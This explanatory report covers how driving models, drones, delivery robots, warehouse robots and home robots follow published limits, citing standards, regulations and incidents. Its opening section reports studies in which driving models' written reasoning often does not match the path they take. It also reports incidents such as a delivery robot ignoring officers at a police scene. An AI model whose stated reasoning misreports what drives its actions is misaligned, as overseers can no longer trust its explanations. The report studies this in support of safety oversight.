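In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that four driving models write before they choose a path. For scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because a model may react to any change of wording.

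Reversing or replacing the stated decision changed the path of one model, Alpamayo-1.5, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For two others, AutoVLA and ORION, such edits had an average effect of about 3%, while deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had an average effect of about 16%. Those two models depended more on whether there was any text than on its meaning. Testing them only with and without the text would have suggested that they used its content, so a test with the wrong context is also necessary.

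The written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what a model will do. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one of its two datasets. An operator therefore cannot take a sentence such as "the ramp is closed, so I will continue on the street" as proof that the closure record determined the route. The edits changed the models' own reasoning, not an outside record, so they test only the last step, from reasoning to movement.

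Quizzing a model has the same limitation. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as what would change if a light turned red, and compared the models' paths with those of human drivers. Accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy of the path (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. When the researchers changed the scene in the prompt, its error against a reference path for the new scene was 2.90 metres. Some models kept nearly the same path whatever the change, some swerved wildly, and others stopped by default.

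### What a run of passes can hide

The closed-ramp example had no entries in 100 runs with the record present, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true chance of failure is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean runs the failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. A car that fails once in 100 encounters would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met 500 closures a week would enter about five of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

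Independence between runs is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 variations at each of ten ramps, and the software either recognises a given ramp's layout or does not. The test then amounts to about ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Adding ramps, sign layouts and crews is therefore more informative than repeating the same ramp in slightly different rain. Simulation makes thousands of runs practical, but the operator has to confirm on a test track or a closed road that simulated cones look like real ones to the software.

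### The evidence that standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case. This is a set of claims about the product's safety, each backed by an argument and evidence for that argument. The standard sets no required test mileage or pass mark, and it calls for an independent assessment of the case. Makers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use.

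A carmaker might claim that its cars stay out of every closure the road agency has published. It would argue that the record reaches each car in time, that the car verifies it, and that the planner obeys it. Message logs could support the claim about delivery, tests with forged and expired records could support the claim about verification, and the four-condition test could support the claim about the planner. The carmaker could also track how many times cars enter closures per 10,000 closures, counting cars with a current record separately from cars without one. Entries by cars with a current record would point to problems in the planner or the matching software, and entries by the other cars would point to problems in delivery and perception.

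The maker chooses the claims in a safety case, so even a well-supported case can leave out the condition that causes most of the trouble, such as late records. The assessor has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence, which is difficult for anyone who has not run such a fleet. The public usually cannot make these checks because companies seldom publish a full safety case.

The pending UN regulation on automated driving also relies on a safety case, along with an audit of the maker's safety management, physical tests, and reports from vehicles in service. California's freeway order sets a narrower condition, that Waymo correct both detection and response. The failure of the June remedy suggests that the department should ask for separate evidence of each. Replaying the November entries with and without the closure record could provide it.

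## What carries over from cars to drones, delivery robots, workplaces and homes

An operator's tests of a robotaxi's road closure data work only if somebody has published the closure. Drones meet that condition best, because national regulators control the airspace and publish its limits as data. Delivery robots face different rules in each city, and some cities have none. In a factory the site manager sets the rules, and in a home the residents do.

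### Airspace zones and flight authorisation

The sky has no signs or cones, so a drone's camera cannot detect the edge of a restricted area, and the pilot or the drone's software has to get the boundary from a map. In the United States the map comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which alone manages the country's airspace. Small drones need its authorisation before any flight in controlled airspace, such as around busy airports.

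Air traffic controllers at each airport reviewed approach and departure routes and helicopter traffic to work out how high a small drone could safely fly nearby, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*. Pilots use apps from approved companies to request permission to fly, and an automated service called LAANC checks each request against these maps, the airspace classes, temporary flight restrictions and notices to pilots, according to the FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*.

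If the ceiling over a park is 100 feet, LAANC can approve a drone flight at 80 feet almost at once. Under the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, a request for 200 feet goes to an air traffic manager if the pilot flies under Part 107, the rules for certified drone pilots. LAANC does not process the same request from a hobbyist.

LAANC gives a yes or no for one flight at one place and height, and no road authority offers cars anything as complete. But the answer comes before take-off and goes to the pilot, not the drone. A Part 107 pilot can apply up to 90 days ahead, and a temporary restriction may appear in the meantime, so the pilot has to check again on the day of the flight.

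Temporary flight restrictions are easy for casual pilots to miss. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, reported that a 26-year-old Texas man faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston. A driver sees a barrier at a closed street, but nothing in the surroundings warns a pilot who has not checked the restriction data.

In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 lets each member state define zones where drones may not fly or need permission, and requires it to publish them in a common digital format. Several classes of drone sold in the EU must have a "geo-awareness" function that uses this data to warn the pilot of a likely breach, but EU law does not require the drone to stop at the boundary.

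The United States is still adding zones where drones are restricted. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed letting the owners of certain fixed sites request drone restrictions over them, a process Congress had called for in 2016. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA publishes proposed rule for protecting critical infrastructure from rogue drones* quotes the proposal's warning that a restriction "would not independently create a physical boundary". In the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the rule as a tool for law enforcement. A restriction's effect would therefore depend on pilots looking it up, and on the police finding those who did not.

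### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, once did more than the law required. In 2013 it introduced GEO, a geofencing system that kept its drones out of restricted zones around places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025 it changed its no-fly zones in the United States to "enhanced warning zones" and replaced its own zone data with the FAA's. The app now alerts pilots, who can choose to keep flying. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year earlier, starting with countries whose official maps met the technical standards (DJI, 2025).

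DJI argues that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had not mandated geofencing in more than a decade. Regulators relied instead on LAANC, training and Remote ID, a broadcast signal that works like a number plate. DJI also says its old geofencing zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's data. According to the company, pilots with instant approval from LAANC still had to wait for a person at DJI to review a separate request, which delayed rescue services as well as businesses.

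Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes posts in which he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and worried about pilots who know little about airspace. Engadget adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams. Even when it is on, Remote ID helps the police find a pilot only after the drone is somewhere it shouldn't be.

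DJI could have addressed its practical complaints without giving up blocking. Using FAA data fixes the mismatch whether the app blocks or warns, and a LAANC approval could have unlocked the drone automatically. DJI's remaining argument, about responsibility, is reasonable against a block that nobody can lift. But a block that the pilot could override with a deliberate confirmation would leave the pilot responsible and still stop somebody who did not know the zone existed.

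DJI also describes GEO as always having been an educational tool, which is hard to accept of a system that required an unlocking licence.

There is little evidence either way on safety. DJI reported no sign of increased risk in Europe after the change, but gave no figures. Engadget cites a drone weighing under 250 grams that damaged a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. That collision happened the week before the US change, while DJI's blocks still applied, so it is not evidence against the warnings. If anything, it suggests that the blocks did not stop every pilot.

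By December 2026 the question had come to include older drones. The US communications regulator put foreign-made drones on a restricted list in December 2025, which generally keeps new models off the US market, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. DJI drones that Americans already own still follow the company's software settings.

The case for leaving the decision to the pilot is weaker when no pilot is watching. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* describes a mandatory connection to an automated data service provider as central to the proposal. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the rules would be stricter for riskier flights, and that drones on the riskiest flights would have to detect all other aircraft nearby. The final rule's contents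 were not yet public when Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA had sent it to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. A company that flies this way has to put the limits into software, because there may be nobody to read a warning in time.

### Pavement robots and the city patchwork

In the United States, the rules for delivery robots depend on how much power the state leaves to the city. Florida gives the robots rights similar to a pedestrian's, and its cities cannot ban them or cap their number. So in June 2026 Coral Gables, near Miami, regulated how they behave, according to Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026). Robots there may not exceed 11 km/h on the pavement, must yield to pedestrians, and may not stand still for more than 30 minutes except when collecting or delivering. The city gave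 the operator, Serve Robotics, six months to adapt.

Software can apply the speed and time limits directly. "Always yield" is harder to apply because it does not specify how much room to leave. The deputy mayor, Rhonda Anderson, complained that the robots travel down the middle of the pavement. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide that keeps to one edge leaves 0.9 metres, about what a wheelchair needs. In the middle, it leaves 0.45 metres on each side, too little for a wheelchair. A rule setting a minimum clear width would have given the company a number to encode.

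Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, had no rules for delivery robots when they arrived. "These robots just showed up on our streets," said councillor Ardy Kassakhian, who added that neighbouring Burbank and Pasadena did not permit them (Butcher, *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*). The council voted 3-2 to bring back a moratorium, then in July chose a regulated trial instead (Butcher, 2026, *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*). By then Serve had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025. In September the city approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, once they sign agreements with the city (Butcher, *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*).

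Chicago's rules for delivery robots vary within the city. Its pilot programme lasts until May 2027, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports, but one alderman has stopped the companies from expanding in the 1st Ward after a residents' survey. The title of Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* overstates the restriction, since Coco kept its existing area on the ward's east side. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that San Francisco limits the robots to less busy districts and that Toronto has kept them off pavements since 2021.

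A drone may not fly in controlled airspace without authorisation, whereas robot companies in Glendale treated the absence of a rule as permission. An operator that wants to avoid making that assumption has to start from the restrictive base state used in operational design domains (ODDs) and keep its robots out of any city whose rules it has not confirmed.

Los Angeles can publish such rules as data. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021), from the city's transport department, LADOT, requires operators to support the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), an open format for exchanging data between cities and fleets. The department can use MDS to publish parking limits and special zones with their own operating rules or fleet caps. MDS can also carry closures, events, speed limits and geofences, according to *Technical Tutorial* (2026) from POLIS, a network of European cities.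 Bergen in Norway adopted MDS for e-scooters and is extending it to taxis and delivery robots.

POLIS reports that providers operating in more than 1,200 cities use MDS. That figure doesn't show how many of those cities publish rules for robots. The Los Angeles text also allows an "alternative method". If a city publishes nothing in MDS, a robot company has to read the ordinance and draw the zones itself, as robotaxi companies do.

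### Robots at emergency scenes

Delivery robots have had the same trouble with emergency crews as robotaxis. On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash robot called Dot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not respond when officers told it to turn back. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that police had to contact the company, which sent a technician to remove it. DoorDash said the robot had "stopped and waited safely", while *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) describes the same behaviour as a refusal to leave.

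DoorDash's description may be accurate, and stopping is a sensible response for a small robot that cannot interpret what is in front of it, but this robot stopped inside the area that police were trying to clear. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots, apparently Serve's, that met beside paramedics treating a man in distress in Hollywood. One backed away after half a minute, but the other stood less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the crew wheeled the man away. In January, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot in Hollywood, and a second ambulance had to finish the journey, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026), which did not give a cause.

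Los Angeles added a remedy to its rules five years before these cases. Operators must keep a contact person available around the clock. When the department notifies them of an emergency, they must "deactivate and remove" every robot in the area and may not send any back until the city agrees.

These provisions resemble California's emergency directives for cars, with two differences. They set no deadline for emergencies, although operators have two hours to deal with a badly parked robot. And a deactivated robot cannot drive itself out, so somebody has to walk into the emergency to collect it. In most emergencies, it would be better to order the robot to leave by the nearest clear route, and to have it collected if that fails.

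### Zones in factories and warehouses

In a factory or warehouse, one organization usually controls the floor, the robots and the map. A central program called fleet control gives each mobile robot its jobs and can limit where it drives. Robots from different makers need a common format for these messages. Two German industry associations publish one, called VDA 5050. Its third major version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), includes zones for robots that choose their own paths.

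| Zone | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| BLOCKED | Stay out. If it finds itself inside, stop and report a critical error |
| RELEASE | Request access and wait for permission before entering |
| SPEED_LIMIT | Already be within the limit when it enters |
| LINE_GUIDED | Follow a set path, with no free navigation |
| PENALTY | Prefer other routes. At the highest setting, enter only if no other route is feasible |

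A manager might mark an aisle where people pick stock by hand as a RELEASE zone. To enter the aisle, a robot adds a request to its regular status message, and fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out. A grant can have an expiry time, which fleet control can extend. If fleet control withdraws a grant, it continues to treat the aisle as occupied until the robot acknowledges the withdrawal.

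This puts into practice the rule suggested earlier for cars, that a machine that loses contact should assume its permissions may have lapsed. The interface also lets the manager choose in advance whether a robot already inside when permission ends will stop, continue on its path or evacuate the aisle. The default is to stop.

Fixed rules also settle conflicts between zones, with one exception. BLOCKED overrides every other zone, and where two speed limits overlap, the lower one applies. But if a zone that sets a single direction of travel overlaps one that allows travel both ways, the robot's behaviour is undefined, so the person who draws the map has to prevent that overlap.

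In this design, if a chemical leaks and the manager marks the area as BLOCKED, robots elsewhere stay out, but robots already there stop where they are. To get them out, the manager must have drawn a RELEASE zone before the leak and set it to evacuate. A robot also does not start using a new set of zones until it receives a second command. Zone messages use "best effort" delivery, in which the network does not resend lost messages, so fleet control has to check each robot's status to confirm which set it is using.

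A robot that loses its connection continues its order up to the last point that fleet control has released. If fleet control has released 30 metres and the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, it can drive for up to 20 seconds on old information. Releasing shorter stretches reduces that time but makes the robot pause more often when the network is weak.

Some robots cannot process zones, and every robot has to declare which zone types it supports. The interface is optional, covers no security measures and must not serve as a safety standard. It cannot protect a person who steps into the aisle after the robot has received permission, so the robot's own sensors have to do that.

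### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law on the robots themselves will change on 20 January 2027, when Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, the new law covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. Maintworld's *Machinery Regulation 2027* adds that six types of machine, including some with AI, will need certification by an outside body, and that makers must keep records of software updates for five years. Those records could show which software a robot was running when it entered a closed zone.

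The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that machines placed on the EU market before the new rules apply fall under the old directive. A warehouse may therefore run identical-looking robots under two sets of rules for years.

The requirements for AI will arrive later. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the detailed duties for AI in machines, such as cameras that detect people or autonomous anti-collision devices, out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the general safety requirements apply in full. Makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but EUROGIP reports that no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. For up to 18 months, a maker may therefore have to prove without an agreed test that a people-detecting camera is safe.

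The Regulation mainly binds makers. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, they must show that a machine conforms and supply instructions that users can easily understand. Whoever runs the site still has to keep the zones and the map correct after installation.

### Homes

A household robot can't get details such as which cupboard holds the bleach or when the baby is asleep from a published data feed. It starts with its maker's general settings and its own camera images, and the people who live there have to supply the rest through spoken instructions, a map with out-of-bounds rooms marked, or written house rules like those in Thea's text files. If they leave something out, the robot has to rely on general knowledge and on spotting the hazard itself, which even the best models often failed to do in the 2026 tests.

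Authority is also harder to establish at home than on the road. A car can check whether a certificate allows its holder to close a street. A household robot that hears "open the medicine cabinet" has to work out whether an adult, a six-year-old or a visitor is speaking, and whether that person may give the order. It can do this by recognising faces or voices, but it may then have to keep biometric data on everyone who comes in.

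The closest evidence on privacy risks comes from delivery robots. La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* reports that two customers in Chicago sued Coco and Serve on 9 October 2026. They allege that the robots measured their faces and hands without written consent, and that the companies keep video and sensor data to train AI systems. One suit also alleges that a remote operator watched the delivery live. Both companies deny collecting biometric data, and Coco says it shares only navigational data.

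Those customers stood beside a robot outdoors for a short time. A household robot would record inside a home every day, even when nobody is there. Illinois law requires a company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects biometric data. Owners can sign for themselves when they buy the robot, but their guests will not have given written consent.

Keeping the data at home reduces the privacy risk but rules out pooled hazard reports and remote assistance, two methods that cars depend on. Pooling has benefits. Coco, for example, says it supplies pavement hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. In a home, though, a hazard report could be a picture of somebody's kitchen, and the remote assistant would be a stranger looking into it. A maker could limit the privacy risk by storing the map on the robot, sending images only when the owner agrees to each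 request, and sharing the type of hazard without the picture.

### Testing the lessons from cars

Five lessons from the robotaxi cases may apply in these settings. In the table, "evidence" means the transfer rests on a recorded event, a first-hand account or a test in that setting. "Practice" means it rests on a rule or design already in use but with no published results, and "analogy" means it rests on reasoning from cars alone.

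| Lesson from cars | Drones | Delivery robots | Factories and warehouses | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits first | Practice: height ceilings are set before anyone asks to fly | Evidence: Glendale had robots before it had rules, and spent months catching up | Practice: managers draw zones, and robots declare which types they can follow | Analogy: owners would have to write the limits and will forget some |
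| Do not rely on an outside alert to stop | Evidence, in part: a drone hit an aircraft while DJI's blocks still applied | Evidence: a robot drove into the Chandler scene and ignored officers | Practice: VDA 5050 is not a safety standard, so robots need their own sensors | Evidence from simulated tests: no alerts exist, and models miss many hazards |
| Rank rules explicitly | Evidence: pilots with FAA approval still waited for DJI to unlock the drone | Analogy: a safe stop may break a rule on where robots may stand | Practice: BLOCKED overrides other zones, and the lower speed limit applies | Analogy: two residents may give opposite orders |
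| Give officials a direct channel | Practice: temporary restrictions reach pilots who check, but not drones in flight | Evidence: Chandler police had to go through the company | Analogy: fire crews would need site staff to clear the robots | Analogy: a stop control on the robot, with no remote access |
| Treat stopping as an action with risks | Practice: DJI drones fly home when they lose contact or run low on battery | Evidence: a robot stood beside paramedics for three minutes | Practice: managers choose between stop, continue and evacuate | Analogy: a two-legged robot falls when its power is cut |

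Evidence supports seven of the 20 transfers, and most of it is a single incident known from press reports, with no published logs. The delivery robot column has the strongest evidence, probably because those robots work in public, where people film them. Bystanders seldom see or film failures in homes and warehouses, so a lack of reported cases there is weak evidence of how often machines fail.

The lesson about outside alerts needs the most adjustment for drones. A drone cannot see an airspace boundary the way a car can see floodwater that no forecast mentioned, so outside data is its only source for legal limits. The lesson still holds for physical hazards such as other aircraft and power lines, which the drone may have to detect by itself.

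Officials most clearly need a direct channel to delivery robots. These have no driver's door and often no roadside voice link, so an officer may have even fewer ways to move one than to move a robotaxi. In a home, a channel for commanding the robot carries a privacy risk, because it could also let officials see into the living room through the robot's camera. But a firefighter in the hallway needs only a switch that makes the robot keep still or move aside.

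Los Angeles illustrates why delivery robots need rules ranked by priority. Its robots may not stand at pavement corners, on crosswalks or kerb ramps, or in bus stop areas. If a robot loses its connection on a kerb ramp, it breaks that rule by stopping, but if it continues, it moves without supervision. The city's rules do not rank these outcomes. A company could do so by letting the robot move to the nearest permitted spot at walking pace, as long as its sensors still work.

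Stopping also fails when many machines do it in the same place. In September 2026 a deployment error sent several Coco robots the same way at once and they blocked a pavement in Chicago, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). San Francisco's power cut had a similar effect on robotaxis.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Emergency stops on factory machines commonly cut power to the motors. That suits a wheeled robot, which rolls to a halt and stays upright. A two-legged robot balances by making constant small corrections with its motors, so without power it falls. This conclusion is based on mechanics rather than accident statistics.

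The fall can be severe. If a robot 1.6 metres tall toppled stiffly, like a uniform pole pivoting at the foot, its head would reach the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gh) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9 m/s

which is about 25 km/h. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and probably land more slowly, but its full weight would still come down on whatever was beneath it, including a child or the person who pressed the button.

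A safer stop would have the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. But this keeps the motors running for another second or two, which is the wrong choice if an arm is pressing somebody against a worktop. The designer could cut the force in the arms at once and keep the legs powered until the robot is down.

Even then, the robot needs information about its surroundings. Kneeling is reasonable on an empty floor but not on a staircase, in a doorway that people need for escape, or over a toddler. A robot that keeps a current record of the floor around it can already have a place to kneel when somebody presses the button, rather than having only a second or two to check for those conditions.
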